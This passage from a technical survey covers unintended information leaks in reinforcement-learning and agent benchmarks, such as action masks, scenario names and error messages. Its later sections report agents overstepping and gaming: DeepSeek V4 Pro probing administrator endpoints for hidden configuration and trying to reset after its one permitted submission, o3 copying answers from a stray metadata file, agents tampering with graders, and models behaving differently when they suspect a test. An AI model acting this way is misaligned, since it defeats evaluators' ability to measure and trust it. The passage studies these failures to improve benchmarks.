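The Brute, which was built to exploit determinism, shows that this could be done. Some evidence suggests that ordinary learning can also come to depend on determinism. Machado and colleagues reproduce results from Hausknecht and Stone, who compared two versions of a method that evolves neural networks to play the games. The version that relied on memorisation did much worse once the researchers added mild randomness. The version trained with random disturbances scored lower in the deterministic games but coped better with the randomness.

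Random starting states are a weaker remedy in Atari. One common method has the agent do nothing for a random number of steps at the start of each game. Machado and colleagues report that algorithms like the Brute still perform well under this method, and that the idle steps have no effect in Freeway. SMACv2 also randomises mainly the start of each episode, but it has far more possible starts, and a policy that receives only the time step cannot distinguish between them.

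### The lives counter

The Atari emulator also reports how many lives remain. DQN used this signal to end each training episode when the agent lost a life, although its evaluation episodes lasted for the whole game. The learning algorithm counts no reward after an episode ends, so it treats losing one life like losing the game, which can teach the agent to avoid dying.

Machado and colleagues recommend ending episodes only when the game is over. They want agents to learn with as little game-specific information as possible, and they cite earlier work in which the lives signal lowered performance. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, add that using the signal makes comparisons unfair to agents that learn without it. Their evaluation protocol, SABER, forbids its use.

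It is unclear how much the lives counter helps an agent. Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow, a successor to DQN, under Machado's recommendations. Its median score fell from 4.20% to 2.61% on a scale where random play is 0% and the human world record is 100%. That drop is almost as large as the gap between DQN and Rainbow when both train under the same rules. But besides losing the lives counter, the retrained agent faced sticky actions and had to choose from all 18 joystick actions instead of a reduced set, so the experiment does not isolate the counter's effect.

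The signal is an inherited field that researchers chose to use. No agent discovered it.

### Previous actions in imitation learning

In imitation learning, including the previous action in the observation can lower a policy's score, as de Haan and colleagues found in experiments on MountainCar (driving an underpowered car up a hill), Hopper (a one-legged robot) and three Atari games. In the tasks with numerical observations, they did not tell the learner which slot held the previous action. In the Atari games, they printed it as a small number on the screen.

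Without the extra field, the policies' scores approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. Policies given the field needed many more demonstrations to score as well, or never did.

Correlations in the recorded data could not identify the harmful field. In MountainCar, the previous action shared 0.654 bits of information with the expert's next action, while the two fields the expert used shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits. A standard correction for the preceding state and action brought all three close to zero, which would wrongly suggest that the expert used none of them.

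The remedy was therefore to try things out in the environment:

1. Train one network that can act with any subset of the input fields. In each training example, a random mask hides some fields, and the network also receives the mask itself.
2. Let the network play whole episodes with different masks and record the total reward.
3. Fit a simple linear model that estimates how much each field raises or lowers the reward, and use it to choose the next masks.
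4. Keep the mask that the model rates highest.

In MountainCar and Hopper, the method found the correct fields within tens of episodes. GAIL, another imitation method, needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper to do as well. For the Atari games, the researchers first had to compress the image into 30 to 50 separate variables. The method then matched the score of policies that weren't given the extra number in Pong and UpNDown, and it improved the score in Enduro. A second version asked the expert what to do in selected situations instead of measuring reward, but it did not work on Atari. Both versions require separable fields, and the results got worse when de Haan and colleagues deliberately mixed the MountainCar fields together.

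The same problem can arise with inputs that any designer would include. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies policies that see several past observations, infer their previous action from them and repeat it. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes a related failure, in which a driving policy that sees its own speed can learn that a stopped car stays stopped. It also analyses a case in which the policy can reproduce part of the required output exactly by copying an input. More data cannot fix this, because copying solves the imitation problem perfectly.

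Recent work has found similar shortcuts in robots that follow spoken or written instructions. Some of these robots respond to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes a direct test. In training, each of two instructions always appears with its own irrelevant visual cue. The test swaps the cues and counts how often the robot attempts the task that matches the cue instead of the one in the instruction. The same swap would work for any field that researchers can edit independently of the task.

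Language models can also pick up such habits in reinforcement learning. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports that models trained to use tools learned to choose a tool because of superficial cues in the prompt, whether or not the task required it. The habit grew stronger as the cue and the task became more closely correlated, and it largely disappeared when the correlation fell below about 80%. Adding a reward for using tools only when necessary eliminated the habit without lowering task performance. The researchers planted these cues in synthetic data, so the 80% figure may not carry over to ordinary training. More worryingly, models seemed to become more susceptible to the cues as they got better at using a tool.

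### Robot position and remaining time

Designers sometimes leave out a field to prevent a shortcut. In Gymnasium's Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah tasks, which use the MuJoCo physics simulator, a robot has to run or hop forward. The observations include the robot's joint angles and velocities but omit its forward position by default.

The policy does not need the robot's position because the ground is the same everywhere and the reward depends on speed, so the best movement at 5 metres is also the best at 50. During training, however, the robot starts near zero and moves forward, so its position roughly tracks elapsed time. A policy that ties its movements to particular distances may fail once the robot goes further than it did in training. In a task such as Reacher, where an arm has to touch a target, positions are essential and the designers include them.

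Whether an agent should have an actual clock depends on the task. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues distinguish tasks with a real deadline from tasks where a time limit is only a convenience for training.

They argue that if the deadline is real, the remaining time is part of the environment's state and belongs in the observation. Their simplest example has two states. In the first, the agent can stay and get no reward, or jump to the second and get a reward of 1. The second is a trap that gives a reward of -1 per step. The best policy is to jump at the last moment, which requires knowing the time. The best an agent can do without a clock is stay in the first state and get no reward.

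Missing time information also makes learning less stable. Two situations that look identical can have very different values if one is a step from the end, and the agent learns an inaccurate average of the two. Pardo and colleagues added the remaining time to the observations in 19 MuJoCo tasks and found significant improvements in performance and stability. In Hopper, the agent learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out to gain a little extra distance. This strategy is legitimate when the task has a fixed length, because nothing that happens after the end counts.

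This behavior would be a problem in a robot that has to keep going. For tasks without a real deadline, Pardo and colleagues leave the clock out of the observations and keep the learning algorithm from treating a time-out as a real ending. A Hopper agent trained this way in episodes of only 200 steps later hopped for at least a million steps, about two hours.

A remaining-time field is unintended only if it reflects a training time limit that will not exist in deployment. Elapsed time provides the same information when the limit is constant, and an agent with memory can track elapsed time without a field.

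### Privileged information during training

Privileged information differs from a leak because the designers plan for the finished policy to work without it. Kamienny, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2020), in *Privileged Information Dropout in Reinforcement Learning*, list three ways of using it in training:

- A teacher model sees the extra information, and a student learns to imitate the teacher without seeing it.
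- The model receives extra training in predicting the hidden information from its ordinary observations.
- The model takes the information as an additional input during training and has to manage without it afterwards.

A related method, which SMAC allows, gives the information only to the critic, the part of the algorithm that estimates how well the policy is doing. Even the policies that received only the time step and agent ID had access to the full state of the battle during training, though not during play.

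The same field can be acceptable in the critic's input but a leak in the policy's. A wrapper that passes the full state to both would create this leak without any change to the environment. Running the trained policy with only the inputs it will have in deployment reveals the mistake, because a policy that depends on the extra field will score much lower.

Privileged information is hard to use well. Kamienny and colleagues tested several methods in a small three-room maze, where the agent saw only the 5 × 5 squares around it and the privileged information was the complete map. Their own method used the map to control how much random noise the network added to its processing of the ordinary view, and it removed the noise after training. Only this method consistently reached the goal from every starting point without the map. A student that imitated a teacher with the map failed when it started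 in the room farthest from the goal.

*Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) points to a general reason for such failures: the student usually cannot reproduce the policy that is best for a teacher with privileged information.

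## Lists of available actions that reveal hidden state

Hidden information can also reach a policy through the list of actions it may take. Many environments send an action mask with each observation, which has one entry per possible action, set to 1 if the rules currently allow that action and 0 if they don't. In the chess environment of PettingZoo, a library of multi-agent games, each observation is a dictionary that contains the usual `observation` and an `action_mask` (Farama Foundation, *Chess*).

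Masks keep agents from wasting steps on invalid actions. PettingZoo's chess has 4,672 numbered moves, but only 20 are legal at the start of a game, so an untrained network that picked at random would find a legal one about once in 234 attempts. Learning code usually applies the mask to the network's output:

$$\pi(a \mid o) = \frac{m_a\, e^{z_a}}{\sum_b m_b\, e^{z_b}}$$

Here $z_a$ is the network's score for action $a$ and $m_a$ is the mask's entry for it. Forbidden actions get a probability of zero, and the probabilities of the allowed actions sum to one.

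In ordinary chess, a mask of legal moves reveals nothing new, because both players see the whole board and can work out the mask themselves. If some pieces are hidden, a mask computed from the full board can reveal where they are.

### A rook and an unseen knight

In Kriegspiel, a chess variant, players see only their own pieces. Internet Chess Club's *Kriegspiel* describes a server where a player who tries an illegal move may learn that it is illegal and should then try a different one.

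In a simplified version without the rules about check, White has a king on h1 and a rook on a1. White knows that the black king is on h8, but Black's only other piece, a knight, could be on any of the remaining 61 squares. As far as White can see, the rook has 13 moves: a2 to a8 and b1 to g1.

Now suppose the program computes White's mask from the true board, and the knight is on a5. The rook can go as far as a5, where it would capture the knight, but it can't reach a6, a7 or a8. The mask has zeros for those three moves, which is possible only if the knight is on a5, so White can narrow 61 candidate positions to one without making a move.

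| Knight's true square | Number of such squares | Rook moves missing from the mask | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| a2 to a7 | 6 | Those beyond the knight on the a-file | 1 |
| b1 to f1 | 5 | Those beyond the knight on the first rank | 1 |
| Anywhere else | 50 | None | 50 |

A knight on a8 or g1 is at the end of the rook's path and blocks nothing, so those squares belong in the last row. If the knight is equally likely to be on any square, the mask reveals its exact square 18% of the time. Otherwise, the mask rules out 11 squares.

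A Kriegspiel player could learn some of this by trying to move the rook to a8. If the server refuses, the knight must be somewhere from a2 to a7. If the server accepts, the rook is on a8, whether or not White wanted it there. The mask shows the results of all 13 attempts at once, without committing White to a move.

Much of the difficulty in a full game is working out where the hidden pieces could be. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess. Throughout the game, Obscuro maintains the complete set of positions consistent with its observations, usually up to a million, and it analyses a random sample of them before each move. A leaky mask would give a program part of this information directly.

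### When the rules already disclose the moves

The same mask would be harmless in Fog of War chess, where players see every square to which their pieces can legally move. White would see the knight on a5 anyway. A player whose pawn is blocked by an opposing piece learns that something is in the way but not what it is, and a mask would reveal no more than that.

Zhang and Sandholm build this property into their definition of a game. If $o_i(h)$ is what player $i$ observes after a history of moves $h$, and $A(h)$ is the set of legal actions, then on player $i$'s turn

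$$o_i(h) = o_i(h') \;\Rightarrow\; A(h) = A(h')$$

Designers can test for this by constructing two situations that should look identical to the agent and comparing the masks. In the Kriegspiel example, a knight on a5 and a knight on d5 look the same to White but produce different masks, so the mask leaks information about the knight's position.

Reconnaissance Chess, another variant with hidden pieces, avoids the problem through its rules. According to ReconChess' *Rules of Reconnaissance Chess*, a player may attempt any chess move. A rook whose path is blocked by an opposing piece stops there and captures it. A pawn that tries to capture on an empty square stays where it is, and the player loses the turn. A program can therefore list a player's options from that player's own pieces. If it used the true board instead, the list would show which pawn captures were possible and so reveal where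 some opposing pieces were.

OpenSpiel, a widely used library of games for reinforcement learning, has a standard mask function, `legal_actions_mask()`. Its documentation recommends the function for removing illegal actions from a network's output and illustrates it with tic-tac-toe, where nothing is hidden. The sample program in *open_spiel Documentation* (2026) plays Kuhn poker, a tiny card game with hidden cards. The program requests the legal actions from the complete game state, while, according to a comment in the code, the algorithm can choose its action from the information available to the player.

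This is safe in Kuhn poker, because a player can pass or bet whatever the cards are. In a game like Kriegspiel, the programmer has to define the legal actions so that they don't depend on unseen pieces. For the rook, this means allowing all 13 moves wherever the knight is and letting the game reject the impossible ones. This mask would still exclude almost all of the 4,672 numbered moves, so it would keep most of the gain in learning speed.

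### Attack range in StarCraft

In SMAC, the mask allows an attack on an enemy only if that enemy is within shooting range, so each attack entry also shows roughly how far away the enemy is. This adds little for agents with normal observations, because units always see further than they can attack. But the policies that otherwise received only the time step and an agent ID had no other information about the enemy.

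A mask can affect behaviour even if the network never receives it as an input. Suppose a policy always gives its highest scores to attacks. The mask removes attacks while no enemy is in range, so the unit moves. Once an enemy comes into range, the unit attacks. The mask causes this switch, even though the policy appears to be reacting to the enemy. A field ablation that hides the mask from the network but still applies it to the output would not detect this effect.

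Ellis and colleagues encountered the problem when they built the Extended Partial Observability challenge, a harder version of SMACv2. The first agent to spot an enemy sees it normally from then on. A random draw gives each other agent a probability $p$ of being able to see that enemy, and if the draw fails, the enemy stays invisible to that agent for the rest of the episode. The recommended setting is $p = 0$, so the agents have to infer or communicate which enemies to attack.

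With the mask still in place, hiding the enemies made little difference, and agents did about as well at $p = 0$ as at $p = 1$. Ellis and colleagues believe that the mask encouraged agents to put heavy weight on attacks, because an attack would go ahead only if it was available. They therefore removed the mask in this setting, and an invalid choice now does nothing. In the final version, agents came close to solving some of the maps at $p = 1$ but struggled to reach modest win rates at $p = 0$.

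The final version also gave the agents six units against the enemy's five. Ellis and colleagues think that in five-against-five battles, the agents were struggling with more basic problems, so the choice of target didn't matter much. The larger gap therefore does not isolate the mask's effect.

SMAC's mask of available actions is a clear example of an inherited field becoming an unintended channel. The mask was redundant when agents could see every enemy in range, but it undermined the task once the designers hid some of those enemies. Nobody prompted the agents to rely on it. The evidence that they did is indirect because it comes from win rates, not from tests of individual decisions.

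### Admissible commands in text games

In a text game, the player reads a description of a scene and types a command such as "open the chest". TextWorld, which generates such games, and Jericho, which runs classic ones such as *Zork*, can both list the commands that would currently work. TextWorld's list is an optional entry, `admissible_commands`, in the information dictionary it returns with the observation. ALFWorld, a set of household tasks built on TextWorld, inherits this entry.

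The case for listing the available actions is even stronger in text games than in chess, because a game that recognises 700 words has about 240 billion possible four-word commands, and nearly all of them are nonsense.

But the list also contains the results of experiments the agent has not carried out. Jericho finds valid commands by trying candidates on a saved copy of the game and keeping those that change the game's state. Suppose the player is carrying three keys and finds a locked chest. If the list includes "unlock chest with brass key" but no such command for the other two keys, the agent can tell which key works without trying any. In *Zork*, a trap door is hidden under a rug. The list would include moving the rug, which draws attention to an object a player might take for decoration.

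Changes in the list can also reveal progress. If pulling a lever silently opens a door elsewhere, the player would normally have to walk around to find out what happened. An agent with the list can return to each room and check whether a new exit is listed, without trying the exits. The commands often name both an object and its use, so a language model can learn what the object is for by reading them.

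The difference between an agent's scores with and without the list combines two effects. The agent no longer has to guess which phrases the game recognizes, and it learns hidden facts. Testing the agent with a list padded with well-formed commands that fail, such as trying the two wrong keys, would separate these effects. The gain from no list to the padded list would mostly reflect easier phrasing, and any further gain with the true list would come largely from the leak.

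### Atari's reduced action set

The Atari joystick allows 18 actions, including doing nothing, but many games use only some of them. By default, most environments in the Arcade Learning Environment leave out actions that have no effect in the game, according to Farama Foundation's *Environments*. Breakout, for example, needs only four: do nothing, fire, left and right.

An agent can learn something about the game's controls from this set that it would otherwise have to discover. Unlike a mask, the set stays the same throughout a game, so it can't reveal where anything is on the screen. Some Atari games also have several modes and difficulty levels, and the reduced set can differ between them, so an agent that plays more than one version might be able to identify the version from the available actions.

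Machado and colleagues made all 18 actions available in their experiments and did not tell the agents which ones had any effect. Toromanoff and colleagues require the full set in their evaluation protocol because it removes game-specific knowledge and makes results easier to reproduce. The reduced set for some games differs between versions of the standard Atari library, and they trace one failure to reproduce results on Breakout to this difference.

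Retraining Rainbow does not isolate the effect of the reduced set either. In *Environment Specifications*, the Farama Foundation asks researchers to report when they use the reduced set because it can greatly affect performance. The full set can make some steps easier, such as starting a game of Breakout. The game does not begin until the player presses fire, alone or combined with any joystick direction. An agent choosing at random therefore has nine actions out of 18 that start the game in the full set, compared with one out of four in the reduced set.

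The recommendation has had limited influence on default settings. The Farama Foundation describes the current `v5` environments as following the best practices of Machado and colleagues. These environments use sticky actions, as the recommendations propose, but still use the reduced set unless the user asks for all 18 actions. The Atari environment in Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* also defaults to the reduced set, with six actions for Pong and four for Breakout. Researchers who keep the default give their agents this information without deciding to, and the agents don't have to discover it.

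### When a mask is justified

Faster learning is a good reason to use a mask if the mask depends only on what the agent has already observed, because the agent could then have worked out the list itself. This condition holds in ordinary chess, Fog of War chess and any game in which the program lists moves from the player's own pieces.

Realism can justify a mask that contains more than this. A person using a website can see that a button is greyed out, even if the reason is a server record they cannot read. Hiding the button's state from an agent would make the task harder than it is for people. This argument works only if the agent will have the same list in deployment. An agent trained with a mask has little reason to learn which actions are invalid, so a policy that relies on the mask to filter its attacks would waste many turns without it.

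Human players of classic text games such as *Zork* had to think of the commands themselves, so giving an agent a list of available actions is less realistic. A developer might still use the list to speed up training, but a score obtained with it is not comparable to a human player's and is weak evidence that the agent can solve the game's puzzles.

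## Names and documentation in tool APIs

Besides a list of valid commands, tool APIs contain tool and argument names, lists of permitted values, error messages and sometimes a full description of the server. Developers write most of this text for other developers, and some of it reveals what an agent is supposed to find out. The best-documented case is the drone benchmark CausalGame, which Chen and colleagues published in July 2026.

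### What the scenario names reveal

An agent in CausalGame sets a defence value for each of several drone components, such as the engine and the antenna. It can fly 200 drones in up to 10 trial deployments. It then submits one final design, which the simulator tests on 1,000 drones. In 13 of the 14 scenarios the agent needs about 75% of them to survive, and in the hardest it needs 55%.

All the scenarios run on one simulator, and in each, a hidden cause makes the obvious reading of the data wrong. In the Antenna Trap scenarios, a working antenna emits signals that help the enemy find the drone, so the best design leaves the antenna unprotected and lets storms destroy it. In the Deployment Zone Trap scenarios, electromagnetic interference makes low-flying drones fail more often, so the remedy is shielding and a signal filter, though the failures seem to call for a stronger engine. The best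 of 30 models averaged 68.0% survival, while Chen and colleagues calculate that the best designs would reach 78% to 85%.

Researchers choose a CausalGame scenario by name. For example, the start command in its *Documentation* ends with `--experiment antenna_trap`. An agent that sees this name knows which component to distrust before it has flown any drones. From `simpsons_paradox`, it can infer that a trend in the pooled data reverses within subgroups, and from `no_selection_bias`, that the flight records are a fair sample. The Deployment Zone names reveal less, since none of them refers to interference or shielding.

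Agents received the name through `action_space`, a request they have good reason to make because it returns the permitted range for each design value. The reply also contained `experiment_name`, which looks like a bookkeeping label that the server passed on with everything else, though its origin is unknown.

### How much the name helped

Survival was on average 18.5 percentage points higher in leaked trials than in the hardened setting, and agents repeated the scenario name at rates of 20% to 62%. Both results warrant some caution.

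An agent can repeat a name without using it, for instance as a title for its report, and it may have read the name somewhere other than the API reply. Both prompt templates in the paper's appendix begin with the heading "Antenna Trap Experiment - Agent Prompt". If agents received that heading, some could have copied the phrase from it, and it would have continued to reveal the phrase after the fix.

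Agents can also use a name without repeating it. According to *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), models acknowledge a cue less often when it appears in a tool's reply than in the user's message. The reported rates could therefore be too high or too low.

The survival comparison has a different problem. Chen and colleagues identified the leaked trials afterwards instead of showing the name in a random half of trials. If the leaked trials came mostly from easier scenarios, their average survival would be higher even if the name didn't help.

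GLM-5.1 went from 66% to 94%, and a difference in which scenarios were included could explain part of that rise. The 66% is almost exactly its average over all 14 scenarios in the hardened results (66.5%), which include two where it scored 30.9% and 26.4%. Its average over the other 12 is 72.8%, so if those two scenarios were missing from the leaked trials, that alone would explain about 6 of the 28 points.

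The 94% is also higher than the calculated optimum of 78% to 85%, and the appendix gives no reason. This may be partly because the calculated optimum is too low for some scenarios. In the hardened results, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 92.6% on `antenna_trap_local_optima`, although the stated optimum for the Antenna Trap family is about 82%. With 1,000 drones per submission, chance should change a result by only a percentage point or two.

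But this cannot easily account for the whole excess. If GLM-5.1 had three trials per scenario before the fix, as it did afterwards, and the leaked trials are the 62% in which it repeated the name, then there were 26 leaked trials, of which at most 18 were Antenna Trap trials. Even if every drone in those 18 had survived, the other eight would need to average about 80% survival for the overall average to reach 94%. In the hardened results, no model averaged more than 79% on any scenario outside the Antenna Trap family.

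Chen and colleagues reran all the trials "under a consistent tool setting" for the final results, so other conditions may have changed too. The name probably helped, because it identifies the crucial component in six scenarios, but 18.5 points is not a reliable estimate of its effect. Showing the name in a random half of each scenario's trials would give a better estimate.

### Reading a reply and exploring the server

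In one of the benchmark's modes, the agent works inside OpenCode, a coding framework that gives it a command line. In this mode, the model DeepSeek V4 Pro often examined the simulator's web server instead of experimenting with drones. It fetched `/openapi.json`, which lists every endpoint (an address on the server that accepts requests). It then called administrator endpoints that returned the true configuration, including each component's health points, which the benchmark's printed prompts describe as hidden.

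In some sessions the agent also tried to reset the game through an administrator endpoint after a failed final submission. According to the printed prompts, an agent can submit only once.

Exploring the administrator endpoints differs from reading `experiment_name` in the reply to a routine request. An agent will come across the name while doing the task properly, but the endpoints are useful only to an agent that has left the task. Chen and colleagues measured repetition of the name across 13 models, but they describe the exploration in only one model and do not say how often it happened.

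The exploration does not seem to have helped. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not finish 14 of 44 runs, and most of these went unfinished because exploring used up the agent's steps. Chen and colleagues count the unfinished runs as failures but leave them out of the survival averages.

In this mode, the agent also inferred from the name `deployment_zone_trap_env_shift` that conditions would change before the final test. There is no report that this led to a better design, and the agent could know that conditions would change without knowing how. In the hardened results, every model averaged between 30% and 35% on that scenario.

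The patch masks the scenario name in `action_space` replies and blocks the agent's container from reaching the administrator and configuration endpoints. Neither change alone would have both hidden the name and prevented the reset attempts.

### Servers that describe themselves

The `/openapi.json` file was probably inherited. FastAPI, a popular Python framework for web servers, generates it automatically at that address, and CausalGame's start command is the usual one for a FastAPI server. A developer has to write the administrator endpoints, but the framework then listed them in the file.

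Inheritance is certain in OpenEnv, whose official example *Openspiel_env Environment Server* also runs on FastAPI. Two unrelated environments, one of them for debugging code, publish the same OpenEnv description word for word. The description includes a pointer to `/openapi.json` and an instruction to call `/state` at any time to inspect the environment's current state.

An agent can exploit this channel only if it can send its own requests to the server and the developer has put something secret in the state. A harness that only passes the agent's actions to `/step` doesn't let the agent send its own requests. There are no reports of agents using `/state` this way.

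Agents may not take a shortcut even when it is advertised, as Engländer and colleagues found with the solution command in AppWorld's help text. DeepSeek V4 Pro's behaviour may therefore be unusual, or it may depend on having a command line and a task that is hard to solve honestly.

### Permitted values and defaults

A schema has to list the options an agent may choose from, and that list can narrow the search. In most Deployment Zone scenarios, the agent picks one of five equipment modules: `radar_boost`, `thermal_shield`, `power_core`, `stealth_coating` or `signal_filter`. Only `signal_filter` works, so a random choice is right one time in five, but the name also hints at the interference that the flight data conceal. The hint is easy to miss. In one session, GPT-OSS-120B chose `stealth_coating`, predicted a comfortable win and got 49.5% survival.

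The list of components can also reveal the scenario family, even with the name masked. Only the Deployment Zone scenarios include the shield, so an agent that finds `shield_def` among its options can tell it is in that family. Offering a useless shield in the other scenarios would prevent this. *PrivacyPeek* (2026), a benchmark that tests what private information agents collect, similarly gives the agent the same eight tools in all 1,182 cases.

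Numerical ranges alone can reveal a shortcut. Chen and colleagues tried a rule that sets every component to 50, the top of the range. It won every time in four of the Deployment Zone scenarios, with about 78% survival, while the language models averaged between 60% and 71% in scenarios of that type. In `antenna_trap_local_optima`, submitting the initial design always won, because the design in the historical records was already close to the best one. These shortcuts are flaws in the tasks as much as in the interface, but an agent can find them in the values it receives at the start.

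Keeping an inherited schema can be safer than editing it. Suppose a developer copies a fault-diagnosis tool with 40 permitted fault codes into a new test where only three of the faults occur. Leaving the 37 unused codes in place doesn't reveal which faults the test uses, but if the developer deletes them, the agent learns that the answer is one of three.

Designers can use meaningless codes for identifiers that the agent does not need to understand. In the example in ARC Prize's *Execute simple action 1*, the API for ARC Prize's puzzle games identifies a game as `ls20-016295f7601e`. Tool names are harder to replace because the agent needs them to choose a tool. *Live API-Bench* (2025) replaced them with placeholders such as `FUNC_0` and `ARG_1`, but did so to test how much agents depend on names and descriptions.

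### Error messages that contain the answer

An error message has to explain what went wrong, and it can easily go on to explain what would have been right. Canedo (2026), in *Self-Reflective APIs*, describes a recipe service that enforces rules a language model is unlikely to know, such as a particular certified brand of gluten-free flour. After each rejected request the agent could try again, up to five attempts in all. The experiment compared three kinds of reply:

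- a generic statement that validation had failed
- a diagnosis in plain English of each broken rule
- the diagnosis plus a structured suggestion with the exact values to use

In an early version, the plain diagnosis did about as well as the structured suggestion because the diagnoses already contained the answers, including brand names and exact amounts. Canedo removed these, but the gap between the two widened less than expected because a script was also copying the task library's `success_criteria` field into every prompt. The field was there to remind the experimenter what success looked like. One entry read "Agent should replace coconut milk with regular milk or cream".

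With both leaks fixed, the success rates were as follows, with 30 attempts behind each figure:

| Model | Generic error | Diagnosis | Diagnosis and suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.0% | 60.0% | 96.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.7% | 46.7% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.0% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

The difference between the last two columns is statistically significant for the Claude models but not for GPT-4o mini. Canedo gives no success rates from before the fix, so the table shows how much an exact answer helps but not how much the leaks had raised the scores.

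The `success_criteria` field, like `experiment_name`, was written for researchers, but the software passed it to the model. Canedo does not say that the field came from an earlier project. The agents used the leaked answers unprompted, but this was hardly misconduct, because an agent has no reason to ignore advice in its own instructions.

A careful diagnosis can still reveal the answer. In a task about meringue, the agents did equally well with and without the suggestion, because knowing the problem was enough for them to work out what to change.

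Telling an agent how to fix its request is good design in a commercial API. The same suggestion would be an unintended channel if someone reused the API to test whether agents can work out the rules. Canedo repeated the experiment with an invented billing service and acknowledges that its suggestions contain "information very close to the answer key". Agents that received the suggestions succeeded in all 90 attempts, while agents that received only diagnoses succeeded in 47.8% of theirs.

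### Tool names as signs of a test

A tool's name can suggest that a task is a test even if it reveals nothing about the answer. This is a problem for tests of conduct, because a model may behave better when a task looks like a test than it would in ordinary use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) summarises a study in which Needham and colleagues identified features that signal an evaluation, including tools for submitting an answer, like CausalGame's `submit_final_design`. Harnesses often add a submission tool to every task to mark when scoring should start, so many tasks inherit this signal.

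File names can also make a model suspect that it is being tested. In *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs*, one of the most common reasons a Claude model gave for this suspicion (43%) involved file paths that seemed designed to test for information leakage.

Invented tools are a particular weakness of Petri, Anthropic's system for automated audits, in which one model makes up a scenario and simulates the tools for the model under test. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) asked a judge model to compare transcripts of coding audits with transcripts of real use and pick out the real one. A perfect imitation would fool the judge 50% of the time. Audits with invented materials fooled it 4.6% of the time, compared with 32.8% when the auditor could draw on real system prompts, tool definitions and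 code.

This experiment does not isolate the effect of the tools, because even its more limited version changed the system prompts along with the tool definitions. *Measuring eval awareness: the realism win rate is fragile* questions whether the measure is robust. Although the audits looked more realistic, the tested model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not cheat significantly more or less often.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes signs of a test that belong to the scenario, such as the model's unusual authority, from avoidable ones, such as inconsistent tool responses. Rewriting the scenarios and filtering out implausible auditor moves lowered the rate at which Claude models showed test awareness by a median of 47.3%. Rates of misaligned behaviour stayed broadly similar in most of the tested models.

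Later results conflict. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* cites evidence that recent Claude models misbehave more when they are less aware of being tested, while some other models show less concerning behaviour when they are less aware. None of these experiments changed only a tool's name, so they do not show how much a name like `submit_final_design` affects behaviour by itself.

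## Metadata files and version history left beside coding tasks

Agents that write code usually have a shell, a tool that runs any command the agent types. The developer of an ordinary tool decides which fields its replies contain, but an agent with a shell chooses what to read. It can list the files in a directory with `ls`, print a file with `cat` and search thousands of files at once with `grep`. The observation $o_t$ then depends on the agent's command as well as on the state, and may include any part of the state that the agent's user account can read.

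Besides the files a coding task needs, an agent can sometimes read grading scripts, environment variables, installed packages, caches and the project's version history. Many of these come with the operating system, the programming language or the version-control software. No schema lists them, so a designer has to inspect the whole disk to know what the interface exposes.

### Answers in a metadata directory

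Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured how often agents take shortcuts in such a workspace. Each agent had a shell, a Python interpreter, no network access and 15 minutes per task. The system prompt gave the locations of the task and the output folder and did not mention monitoring. The tasks belong to four families, each with six steps:

- data pipeline: clean event logs, train a small model on them and report how well it does on hidden data
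- log forensics: find an anomaly in a service log, trace its cause and write a script that fixes it
- performance optimisation: make a program faster without changing its results
- multi-file reconstruction: rebuild a dataset from fragments and repair the errors

Agents did some steps separately and others in chains of up to seven, in which later steps need the output of earlier ones. A grader outside the sandbox (the isolated environment where the agent works) recomputed the correct answers. A separate program went through the log of every command, file read and file write, and flagged six types of exploit:

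- leakage, which means taking answers from information beside the task
- tampering with the code or settings that measure success
- skipping a required step and faking its output
- satisfying a format check without doing the work
- writing code that handles only the visible tests
- disrupting the evaluation, for example by causing a timeout

A run can be correct and still contain an exploit. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found three false alarms, in which an agent had listed a directory without using what it saw. Thaman also checked 50 unflagged runs and found no exploits.

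In one task, OpenAI's model o3 had to search a 50 MB service log for the IDs of requests with certain error codes in a certain time window. An honest solution takes about eight tool calls. Instead, o3 listed the task directory, found `_meta/trace_index.json`, a file that the task description did not mention, and copied the IDs from it. This took two calls, and the grader marked the answer correct. Without the metadata directory, o3 solved the task honestly.

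### How often agents exploited the workspace

Thaman tested 13 models from four companies. These are the rates for seven of them, counting all six types of exploit:

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard variants |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
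| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Leaks made up only 24% of exploits. The 13 models' standard exploit rates average 4.6%, so agents probably used leaked information in about 1% of standard runs. The true figure could be higher, because runs with both tampering and a leak were categorized mainly as tampering. The models with the highest overall rates mostly tampered or faked steps, while leakage was the main type of exploit in several models with low rates. The table therefore does not show which models are most likely to read a stray file.

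The hard variants have 2 to 10 times as much data, tighter limits and more decoys. The median honest solution grew from 12 tool calls to 23, and exploit rates rose for all 13 models. The worked example with the 95% field predicts this rise when honest testing becomes less rewarding. The rise also fits the reasons models gave. Among models that show their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit rationale, often about saving effort. Thaman says the same exploits were available in both variants, although the extra decoys may have added some temptation.

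Rates also jumped in chains of five or more steps. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the agent cannot see, so the agent can no longer confirm that its work is right.

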